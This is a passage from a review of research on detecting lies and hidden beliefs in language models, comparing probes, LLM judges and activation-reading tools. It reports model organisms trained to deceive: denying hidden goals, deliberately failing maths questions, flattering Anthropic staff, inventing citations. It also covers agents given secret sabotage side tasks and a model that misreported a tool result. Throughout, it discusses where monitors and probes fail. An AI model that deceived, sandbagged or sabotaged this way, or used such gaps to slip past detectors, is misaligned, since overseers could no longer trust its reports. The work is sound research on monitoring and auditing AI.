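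A separate problem is that a probe's readings can shift when the model plays a character other than the assistant. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses the term "default belief" for what a model consistently says as a plain assistant with no incentive to lie. If a developer wants a probe to report the default belief, one whose readings follow the character will give the wrong answer.

The evidence on how much probe readings follow the character a model plays is mixed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026) found that training models to adopt historical personas barely changed their truth probes' readings. Ghosh reports similar results with prompts and with a light form of training, so the use of prompts probably doesn't fully explain the difference. According to the June paper, its probes, which were trained on plain factual statements, may track how coherent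 or likely a statement sounds when the statement is a plausible old belief.

That paper did find a signal that distinguished falsehoods the persona should accept from those it should reject, and it was almost at right angles to the truth direction. This signal may be part of the separate route in Ghosh's experiment, but someone would have to test that by removing it and seeing whether the answers change. A developer who trained a truth probe on the plain assistant would have other reasons to retest it when the model is in character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that models encode even a trait such as assertiveness differently under different personas, and that how well a probe works varies with the persona.

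## Lie detectors tested on models that are known to lie

A truth probe scores whether a piece of text is true, regardless of who wrote it, while a lie detector has to compare what the model asserts with what it believes. Suppose the delivery-date model quotes an old comment, "handles leap years correctly", to say that the comment is wrong. A truth probe should score the quoted words as false, but a lie detector should not flag the message.

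Researchers could build a lie detector by applying a truth probe to the model's own assertions, or by looking for other traces that lying might leave. Interrogation works on people, to the extent that it does, because liars are more likely to be stressed. But Smith and colleagues point out that people can lie without being stressed. A detector that relies on such a side effect will miss any lie that doesn't produce it.

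To test a detector, researchers also need a rule for telling lies from mistakes. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) counted a wrong answer as a lie if the same model answered the question correctly when asked normally. This rule assumes that the model's belief is the same under both prompts.

### Four detectors

Pacchiardi and colleagues guessed that after lying, a model would answer later questions differently, even unrelated ones. They wrote 48 yes-or-no questions, ranging from "Is it ever wrong to lie?" to nearly nonsensical ones about purple breezes. They asked each question straight after the suspected lie, resetting the conversation to that point each time, and trained a logistic regression on the answers to detect lies. Their training examples came only from GPT-3.5 after it was told to lie about facts. The detector also worked on other models, on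 models fine-tuned to lie, and on lies that models told while playing a salesperson, though the researchers did not fully understand why.

Later versions of this unrelated-questions classifier use the model's probabilities instead of its answers. If $x_k$ is $\log \Pr(\text{yes}) - \log \Pr(\text{no})$ for question $k$, then

$\Pr(\text{lie}) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k x_k + b\right)$,

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and training sets the weights $w_k$ and $b$. This doesn't require access to the activations.

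The Apollo probe does. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, described it in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Each training example combines a factual sentence with an instruction either to be honest or to deceive, and leaves out the sentence's last five words. The remaining words are the same under both instructions, so the probe has to learn how the activations differ when the model is under orders to deceive. To score a new answer, it averages its readings over all $n$ tokens of the answer, leaving out any written reasoning:

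$s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot h_i + b)$.

The Did-You-Lie probe comes from Cooney, who worked with David Africa and Geoffrey Irving at AISI. It asks the model "Did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no". For training, the team asked models which country a famous city is in. Some prompts called for honesty, some for a lie followed by a confession, and some for a lie that the model would go on to defend. An honest model and one that defends its lie both say "no", so the probe can't rely on the word alone. (Anthropic had taken a similar approach with sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger.)

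The remaining detector is a second language model that reads the chain of thought. Cooney's team gave GPT-5.5 Pro the whole conversation, including the reasoning, but withheld the system prompt, where any instruction to lie would appear. GPT-5.5 Pro rated its confidence that the model had lied from 0 to 10, and the team counted scores of 8 or more as lies.

In the delivery-date session, the judge would look for a sentence such as "the test is now fake, but I'll say it passes" in the model's reasoning. The Apollo probe would run on the model's message to the developer, and the other two detectors would rely on questions put to the model after it had sent that message.

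### Setting the threshold

Every detector produces a score, so researchers need a threshold above which an answer counts as a lie. They usually set it by running the detector on ordinary, presumably honest answers and choosing the score that only 1% of them exceed.

The Apollo probe's best-known result depended on how its threshold was set. Its developers reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with false alarms on 1% of honest answers. When Cooney's team repeated the work, they could match that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The threshold was supposed to be the 99th percentile of the answers' average token scores, but the code used the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across all the answers. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the same set of role-played lies.

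The two procedures can produce different false alarm rates. Suppose that 98 of 100 honest answers are 200 tokens long and score low, while the other two are five tokens long and score high. The short answers supply only 10 of the 19,610 tokens, or about 0.05%, so they hardly affect a threshold based on tokens. Both will exceed it, making the real false alarm rate 2% instead of 1%. The original paper had warned that small choices, such as which layer to read, could change the catch rate a great deal.

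Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold. It is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared. A detector that catches 60% of lies and clears 98% of honest statements scores 0.79, and one that never flags anything scores 0.5. AUC measures only how well the scores rank lies above honest statements, so it does not depend on the threshold.

### A trained liar may not be lying

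To test a lie detector, researchers can instruct a model to lie or train it to. Smith and colleagues point out that a model instructed to lie may be role-playing, or that the prompt may change what it believes. They showed several models the role-play prompts from *The MASK Benchmark*, and the larger, newer ones mostly judged them implausible as real instructions. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written such a prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

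Training a model to lie seems to avoid this problem, because the lie no longer depends on a fictional scenario. But a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex without representing it as false.

Smith and colleagues suspect that some trained models are acting out of habit rather than following a plan to deceive. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever it sees a certain name has probably just learned a response to the name. It might even have learned that the name changes which answer is right. The internal states behind a habit and a plan may have little in common, so a detector that works perfectly on one could miss the other.

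To show that a trained model is lying, a researcher has to show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. The researcher can therefore test a new detector only on lies that an existing method can expose, at least in some setting. The test leaves out the lies that matter most to a developer, which are the ones no existing method can expose. If the researcher accepts weaker evidence of what the model believes, some of the labels will be wrong, and even a perfect detector will get a poor score.

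The obvious remedies also make it hard to establish whether a model is lying. If researchers train the model to hide its belief more thoroughly, they lose the behaviour that would have shown it had the belief. If they use its chain of thought as evidence, they label deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write it down.

When Cooney's team surveyed seven existing families of trained model organisms, they found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Many of the creators had built them to test auditing methods and had checked only that the hidden behaviour appeared. Several families were also based on Llama 3.3 70B, which describes itself unreliably. Even with no hidden behaviour trained in, it claimed to have four such behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

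### The June 2026 experiments

Cooney's team tested the four detectors on both kinds of lie. For prompted lies, they took trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then asked them again with either one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty or one of 64 that encourage lying. The lying prompts used methods such as pressure, role-play and direct orders, and half of them also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged.

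The test covered 31 openly available models, with between 2 billion and about a trillion weights. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between balanced accuracy and a general capability index ranging from 0.41 to 0.71. This is some evidence that it becomes easier to tell whether a model is being honest as models improve, at least when the model lies on request. But even on GLM-5.1, one of the strongest models in the study, the best detector that didn't read the chain of thought reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91.

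The judge's results also depended heavily on whether it had any reasoning to read. It scored 0.95 or more on most of the stronger models, but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason in writing before it answers. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions both scored 0.84 on that model.

For trained lies, the team built seven types of model organism. Four have hidden habits: one steers users away from requests that could harm animals, one flatters people who seem to work at Anthropic, one invents citations on AI safety, and one promotes itself over other models. A fifth assumes the user is a woman, and a sixth assumes the user is a man. The last deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English. All of them deny the behaviour when asked. The team trained each type on two versions of Qwen with 27 billion weights, but dropped one organism that did not lie consistently,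 leaving 13.

To train a model organism, the team wrote a system prompt that described the hidden behaviour and told the model to reason about it openly but deny it in its answer. They collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions under this prompt, had another model tidy them up, and then trained the original model to give the tidied responses without the prompt. They acknowledge that the resulting models may still resemble models following a prompt, and that lying learned by accident in training could look quite different inside a model.

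They checked the hidden beliefs in two ways. First, they kept a response only if its chain of thought clearly showed the belief. But they had trained the models on that reasoning, so the reasoning might have become a reflex too. Second, they gave some of the organisms unfamiliar tasks in which the belief would matter without anyone asking about it, such as translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective has to match the speaker's gender.

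On such tasks, the organisms with a belief about gender acted on it 60% of the time in the older version of Qwen and 78% in the newer one, compared with 49% for the best comparable organism from earlier work. The maths organism reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles. The team didn't expect 100%, because a model can often answer such questions well without using the belief.

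The detectors that don't read the chain of thought had much worse median scores on these model organisms than on lies the same base models were prompted to tell.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
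| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy on trained lies was close to chance, but its AUC was 0.75, which means that it scored a lie above an honest answer three times out of four. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from the threshold, which was set using answers to everyday requests and was wrong for questions about hidden goals. Calibrating the probe on similar questions could probably raise its balanced accuracy above 0.52, though an AUC of 0.75 would still leave many errors.

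Training was not the only cause of the drops in score. The team also gave an untrained Qwen model the system prompts for the two gender organisms, so that it told the same lies on instruction. The Apollo probe scored 0.50 and the unrelated questions 0.51, so these two detectors could not detect that kind of lie even when it was prompted. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted lies, so its drop on the trained organisms more likely came from the training itself.

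The judge did best on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the test favoured it. The judge read the models' chain of thought, and the team had kept only lies where the chain of thought showed the hidden belief. The team also never told the models to keep signs of lying out of their reasoning, as a model trying to evade a monitor might. The score mostly shows that a good judge can find evidence of a lie when researchers have already confirmed that the evidence is there.

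Cooney's team concluded that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful as one auditing tool among several.

### Liars' Bench and the variety of lies

*Liars' Bench*, by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), had already found much the same weakness. It includes both prompted and trained lies, and varies what the model lies about and its reason for lying. In many of its settings, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions method had balanced accuracy close to chance.

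Kretschmar and colleagues did check the beliefs of their own model organisms, but by a looser standard. They counted a model as lying if it held the contrary belief in any context, while Cooney's team required it to hold that belief at the moment it lied. One of Kretschmar's organisms does badly on reading questions when the prompt contains a phrase from a certain family. The test phrases had not appeared in training, which Kretschmar and colleagues took as evidence against a memorised reflex. Cooney's team replied that the model could have learned a reflex to the whole family of phrases.

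Some of the prompted lies are doubtful as well. In one setting, a user asks a multiple-choice question about biology, says that a correct answer will help make a weapon, and demands a one-letter answer. If the model picks a wrong letter after answering correctly in harmless contexts, the benchmark counts a lie. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan, so it may not have been trying to deceive the user. An automated check by Cooney's team disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the Llama samples marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest, so some of the marked lies may have been correct answers.

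The near-chance scores in *Liars' Bench* probably come partly from real failures of detection and partly from statements that were not lies. The June experiments are stronger evidence because they reproduced the failure on models whose beliefs researchers had checked more carefully.

Another explanation is that lies don't have much in common. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUC by only 0.032 with a single general probe, but by 0.108 when they chose the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results. The choice of instructions used to train a probe accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and use a probe built for it, but a developer who doesn't know what a model might be hiding would find this hard to do. When Cooney's team retrained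 the Apollo probe on the more varied data from this work, its median on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to say whether they themselves had lied. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, then trained Gemma 3 models on half the types of lie and tested them on the rest. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Training on lies that denied one kind of ability helped the models detect lies that denied another, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The detectors seemed to learn features of each setting rather than features the lies shared.

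About 25% of their labels also changed when a stronger model reviewed them with full information. In one setting, Hopkins and colleagues put a star beside a wrong answer, and the tested model chose it and then gave a plausible reason that never mentioned the star. They had labeled this a lie, but the part of the computation that produces the explanation may have no access to the real cause of the choice. In that case, the model would be inventing a reason without concealing anything, and training could not teach it to report the real cause.

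### The *Telling FIBS* experiments

In October 2026, a team from FAR.AI reported much better results with probes in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). They set aside the question of intent and tried to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. They distinguished two kinds. A contextual falsehood contradicts something earlier in the same transcript, as when a model reads that a test failed and then says it passed. An introspective falsehood can't be identified from the transcript, because it depends on what the model believes. For example, a denial of a hidden goal is false only if the model has that goal.

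Contextual falsehoods are much easier to label because the label is the same for every model. The team collected 163,016 transcripts, half of them with a falsehood, in 28 families. About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, to which the team added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. Another 18% come from models that lied in deception games, under pressure or while playing a disreputable character. The rest cover special cases, such as assistants misreporting what their tools returned. The team estimates that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Most of the situations are artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any written reasoning.

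The probes also read more of the model than the June probes did, each using six layers spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the network. The simplest averages six linear probes, one per layer. The most complex, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines information across the layers and every token of the last exchange.

For many of the tests, the team added a question about the model's previous answer, wrote the reply themselves, and compared the probe's scores for two replies. If $f$ is the score and the question is "Did you respond truthfully?", then

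$c = f(\text{"Yes."}) - f(\text{"No."})$.

After a lie, "Yes" is false and "No" is true, so $c$ should be high. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No" after the faked test, then $c = 0.6$. After an honest repair that also happens to raise the probe's scores, it might give 0.7 to both, so $c = 0$. Subtracting removes the part of the score that comes from the session and is the same for both replies. FAR.AI had earlier called it an open question whether detectors work on words the model did not choose, and these results suggest that they can.

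The team first used the probes to catch sabotage. They gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to complete a harmful side task. In two collections of such tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the best probes distinguished harmful steps from harmless ones with AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The best language models that monitored only the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976 and cost much more to run. The gap was wider with false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, where one probe on the largest Qwen model had a detection rate 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of the monitor Kimi K3. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving when the team ran out of training data.

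The comparison somewhat favours the probes. The agents' instructions described the side task, so their activations could reflect it. An agent that came up with the sabotage itself might be harder for a probe to catch. The monitors saw neither the instructions nor the agents' reasoning, and some of the strongest commercial models did badly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests.

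Introspective falsehoods are a better test of whether probes can detect a hidden belief. One experiment used only exam questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that the answer key gave a different answer. Sometimes the model switched to the hinted answer and argued for it without mentioning the key. On most of the larger models, the axial probe separated these answers from honest ones almost perfectly.

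In another experiment, Chinese models answered 90 politically sensitive questions. On every model but the smallest, all the probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUC of at least 0.98. However, the team used only the answers that a judge had rated extremely deceptive or extremely truthful, and excluded the other 81% to 92%.

### Eight organisms with hidden goals

The most direct comparison with the June results uses the seven organisms that Cooney's team had trained on the newer version of Qwen. Hollinsworth and colleagues added an eighth, which recommends an invented company called Bird Labs when a user asks about renting computer chips and the system prompt describes that user as an enterprise customer. With free customers, it behaves like the original model.

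The team asked each organism about its own goal and about goals that only the other organisms had. The same denial could then be a lie from one organism and true from another, so a monitor that saw only the visible answers could not tell which denials were lies. The team removed the written reasoning, asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and applied the axial probe. They compared the probe with the organism's self-report, which is how much more probability it gives to admitting the lie than to denying it.

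| Organism | AUC, probe | AUC, self-report | Lies caught at 2% false alarms, probe | Lies caught at 2% false alarms, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic staff | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Fails maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| Assumes user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
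| Assumes user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Median | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% | 39% |

The AUCs are far better than chance for nearly every organism, but the probe would still miss more than half the lies in a typical case if a developer allowed only 2% false alarms. It also has no overall advantage over the model's own probabilities. These models deny their goals but give the admission more probability after a lie than after an honest answer, which suggests that they conceal less thoroughly than a model that really tried to would. Similarly, Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B could identify lies with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked.

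The probes in *Telling FIBS* detected lies without access to the organisms' reasoning, so they could not have copied the answer from it. The subtitle's claim that they "Catch Unverbalized Deception" still needs some care, because the team kept only lies where the reasoning had shown the hidden goal. In the exam experiment, too, the reasoning of Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3 mentioned the hint in at least 98% of the deceptive cases. Whether the probes can detect a lie that the model never put into words is still untested on these organisms because, as Smith and colleagues noted, nobody has another way to label one.

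The probe's readings on the Bird Labs organism depended heavily on which type of customer the model was talking to. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to an enterprise customer, but only 2% of the same denials to a free customer. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free customers "believes" that it has no hidden goal. The weights are the same in both cases, and one line of the system prompt determines which character the model adopts. A developer who questioned the model only as a free customer would get a denial that the probe didn't flag, and wouldn't learn how the model treats enterprise customers.

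The organism that fails at maths is harder to interpret. The team argues that the probe missed its lies because the model may not believe it has the goal of underperforming when someone merely asks about it. They point out that, in its reasoning, the model tends to write "I am trained to" underperform, rather than "I do". When they put a maths question and the model's own wrong answer earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

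This could mean that the example activated the model's belief. But the example also put evidence of the behaviour into the transcript, which makes the denial more like the contextual falsehoods in the probe's training data. The team that built the organism had also reported good evidence that it held the belief, since on 94% of new maths problems it reasoned about underperforming. If researchers can explain a missed lie by saying that the model did not hold the belief at that moment, they need an independent way to check this, which leads back to the same circularity.

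### How far this changes the June results

To compare the axial probe with the Did-You-Lie probe, Hollinsworth and colleagues measured its AUC against honest answers to control questions, as Cooney's team had done. The median over the seven shared organisms was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe in June. The axial probe scored higher on the organisms with hidden habits and on those with a belief about gender, but slightly lower on the maths organism (0.70 compared with about 0.74). The comparison is partly uneven because the axial probe read these answers with the written reasoning still in place, and the June figures average over both versions of Qwen.

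Probes now appear able to detect lies produced by training rather than by a prompt, although the June results had suggested that they largely could not. On the same model organisms, probes with more varied training data and access to several layers extracted much more of the information in the activations. Single-layer linear probes trained on the new data had median AUCs of 0.74 to 0.86 at the four deeper layers, so the more elaborate design seems to account for roughly half of the improvement or more. The team has not separated the effects of the other differences.

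This also weakens the case against a general-purpose detector, though it doesn't settle the question. Hopkins and colleagues found that more varied data did not help, but they trained models to report their own lies in words, and noted that methods based on internal representations might do better.

The new results are much weaker evidence against the June conclusion about high-confidence claims. A detector that catches 40% of lies and clears 98% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.69, slightly above the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65. The two figures come from different questions, and a looser threshold would raise the new one but also cause more false alarms. Still, if a developer asked one of these models about its hidden goal and the detector raised no alarm at that strict threshold, the developer would have little reason to believe the model's denial. Neither team trained its models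 to evade the probes.

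## Turning activations into words to find a hidden belief

A probe detects only what its training labels mark. A developer has no reason to train one to look for fake tests unless they already suspect that the delivery-date model is faking its test. Other methods translate activations into words, so a researcher can read what the activations represent without deciding in advance what to look for. Much of the evidence about these methods comes from models that researchers trained to keep a secret.

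### One hidden word

In the party game Taboo, a player has to describe a word without saying it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to do this, each with a different secret word. Each model's training conversations never included its secret word, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was learning to give. The models also learned not to confirm a correct guess.

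The researchers expected a model to represent the word internally in order to hint at it, and they looked for it with two tools. The logit lens relies on the step that normally comes last, in which the model multiplies its final activation by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token. Researchers apply the same matrix to the activation $h$ at an earlier layer. Leaving out some rescaling,

$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h)$,

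where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is roughly what the model would write next if it stopped computing at that layer.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large stock of features, with only a few active at once:

$h \approx d_0 + \sum_k f_k d_k$, with most $f_k$ equal to zero.

Each $d_k$ is a fixed direction, and $f_k$ is the strength of feature $k$. Someone then has to label the features, often by looking at the texts that activate them most. The autoencoder in this study had about 16,000 features. One corresponded to "smile" and was strongly active while the model with that secret gave its hints.

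To get a guess from the logit lens, the researchers averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the whole response, dropped the words the model had written, and took the most probable token left. With the autoencoder, they took the feature with the highest average strength. They compared these guesses with those from several methods that need no access to the activations. One such method was prefilling, in which the researcher writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret word is", and lets the model finish it.

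| Method | Models whose word came up at least once in 10 tries | Correct guesses, all tries |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Trick questions | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Prefilling before the game | 15% | 2% |
| Prefilling after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| A second model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% | 12% |
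| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

The internal tools worked much better than asking questions, but with one guess they did worse than prefilling after a few turns or reading the hints. Cywiński and colleagues give little weight to the second model's success because a model hiding an objective would probably not offer hints about it.

### Three kinds of secret

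*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, October 2025) added two more kinds of secret. One model receives an instruction written in Base64, a standard code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for instance by replying in Polish, but never reveals it. Another model answers every question as if the user were a woman (or, in a second version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

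A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, received one exchange and the output of one tool, then tried to guess the secret. On ordinary prompts, readings from the logit lens and the autoencoders improved its guesses in most settings. The same readings from the original model, before the secret-keeping training, gave almost no help, so the tools were detecting something the training had added.

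On prompts that demanded the secret outright, questioning from outside did better. Prefilling the reply had a success rate above 90% for both the coded instruction and the user's gender. So did making the model write the user's next message, perhaps because it had learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant. The best internal tools scored 52% on the coded instruction and found the Taboo word only 4% of the time, according to Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*. (For the instruction, the score measures how close the best of five guesses came to its meaning.)

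Nearly every method failed to recover the Taboo word when the prompt demanded it. A model whose secret word was "gold" would often complete a prefilled reply with a wrong word, such as "secret". But when the researchers also asked for the word in another language, the success rate rose sharply. They suspect that training had suppressed the English token but left the concept intact.

Cywiński and colleagues explain the internal tools' weaker results by noting that a model can refuse a question without using its secret. The activations during a refusal may then contain no trace of the secret. A developer could have the same problem if they ask the delivery-date model about its test and read the activations during a curt denial. Reading them while the model works on the test might be more effective.

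In the first draft of the October study, the Taboo and gender models were trained only on conversations related to their secrets. This biased their activations towards the secrets in general and made the internal tools look unrealistically good on Taboo. The final version corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related conversation. The May models seem to have been trained only on Taboo games, so the May success rates are probably too high as well.

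### Training a model to answer questions about activations

The logit lens returns single words, and an autoencoder returns features that someone has to interpret. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) instead trained a language model, which they call a decoder, to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations.

To make a training example, they give the target model an instruction followed by a question, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" They record the activations and have a third model write a question and answer about the resulting behaviour: "How will the assistant speak?" "Like a pirate." The decoder starts as a copy of the target model. The researchers insert the recorded activations $h$ into its first layer in place of ordinary text, add the question, and adjust its weights to increase

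$\log \Pr(\text{answer} \mid h, \text{question})$.

Many examples leave out the activations recorded at the instruction. Otherwise the decoder could learn to read the word "pirate" directly, without learning how the instruction affected what came later.

The decoder could sometimes recover information that was ambiguous in the visible text. In one example, a model with a hidden instruction to play Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote a sentence about a codebreaker. A reader might just as easily have guessed Alan Turing, but the decoder named information theory as the character's most famous discovery. Across a set of hidden instructions, the decoder was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4, which saw the user's message and the reply.

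Karvonen and colleagues trained decoders on a wider range of tasks and called them activation oracles. They kept the questions about hidden instructions, added yes-or-no questions about texts ("Is this statement true?"), and had the oracle guess the words just before or after the point where an activation came from. This made about a million examples. An oracle takes an activation $v$ at a placeholder word and adds it to its own activation $h$ at an early layer, after scaling it to the same length:

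$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \dfrac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$.

The oracles had not been trained on activations from a model with a secret, but with one direct question they found the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal tool. On the coded instruction they scored 59%, up from 52% for the earlier tool but still far below prefilling. On the user's gender, where guessing would score 50%, an oracle trained only on Pan and colleagues' data reached 91%, about the same as the earlier tools. With the next-best learning rate, it reached only 65%.

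The researchers also taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name. It correctly answered questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" about 14% of the time for the openly available models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The facts were not in the prompt, so the oracle must have gotten at least some of them from the activations.

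In all these tests, the oracle was trained on the original model, before anyone added the secret. A developer auditing a new model may not have a copy without the secret. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracles often guess wrong and give an answer even when they have little evidence for it.

### Readings that may come from the oracle itself

*Activation Oracles* used models with deliberately added secrets. Researchers then tried the published oracles on more realistic tasks, with poor results. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (March 2026) reports that 49.4% of the answers were vague or generic. One example was that the model "is uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any maths problem. More specific answers were often made up. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle's output described the model as considering arrangements of the letters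 in "BANANA".

It is also hard to tell where a correct answer came from. More than half of an oracle's training is guessing nearby words. If the text has just mentioned modular arithmetic and the oracle reports that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, it may only have recovered the text from the activations. An oracle is also a language model, so it can answer from its own knowledge. On questions about topics that Chinese models censor, its answers were as good or better when the researchers gave it no activations.

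In one experiment, a model worked on problems with either all the information it needed or some of it withheld, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. To keep the nearby words the same, the researchers inserted identical text into both pieces of reasoning, then asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 pairs, and it wrongly answered yes in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing.

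The activations at those words may not have reflected the missing dimensions, so this result alone doesn't prove that the oracle overlooked something. In another test, however, the activations did contain the relevant information. The researchers used the oracle to detect whether a model had changed its answer to please the user, and the oracle's AUC was at most 0.60. A simple probe on the same activations reached 0.77, though that figure is probably too high because the researchers scored the probe on its own training examples.

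The oracles were very good at noticing artificial changes. When the researchers added a faint "pirate" direction to a model's activations, the oracle detected it before any sign appeared in the text. Training a secret into a model may have a similar effect, which would explain why the oracles did well on secret-keeping models and badly elsewhere. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that oracles were somewhat less vague and made up less when trained on text that the target model wrote itself and on questions that can't be answered from nearby words.

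### Rebuilding an activation from its description

An oracle, like a reporter, can be trained only on questions whose answers researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at Anthropic, that doesn't need such answers. It scores a description of an activation by whether another model can rebuild the activation from it.

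A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both made from copies of the target. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of one word of a fixed prompt and writes an explanation $z$, which is a few short paragraphs of text. The reconstructor reads only $z$ and outputs a list of numbers, $R(z)$, of the same length as $h$. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

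$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$.

The reconstructor learns to predict $h$ from $z$ by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations for each activation and earns a higher reward for those that lead to a closer reconstruction.

Training would make little progress from two untrained copies, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and describes what a model might be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.

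To measure progress, the researchers compare the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, $\bar h$:

$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \dfrac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$.

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the autoencoder explains 70% of the variance. It typically explains 30% or 40% after the rehearsal alone and between 60% and 80% after the full training.

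The loss doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the rehearsal, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. To check for a code in the finished autoencoders, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

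The researchers also edited explanations to see whether the target model's behavior would change. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced every reference to the rabbit with one to a mouse, converted both the original and edited explanations back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and most often ended its line with "mouse" or "house", though the change worked cleanly only about half the time.

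In a case similar to the faked delivery-date test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It told the user that the answer was 491 and didn't mention the conflict with the tool. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. They referred to deception only at the misreported answer, and the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how features influence an output, also showed that the earlier calculation had outweighed the tool's result.

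### What the explanations invent

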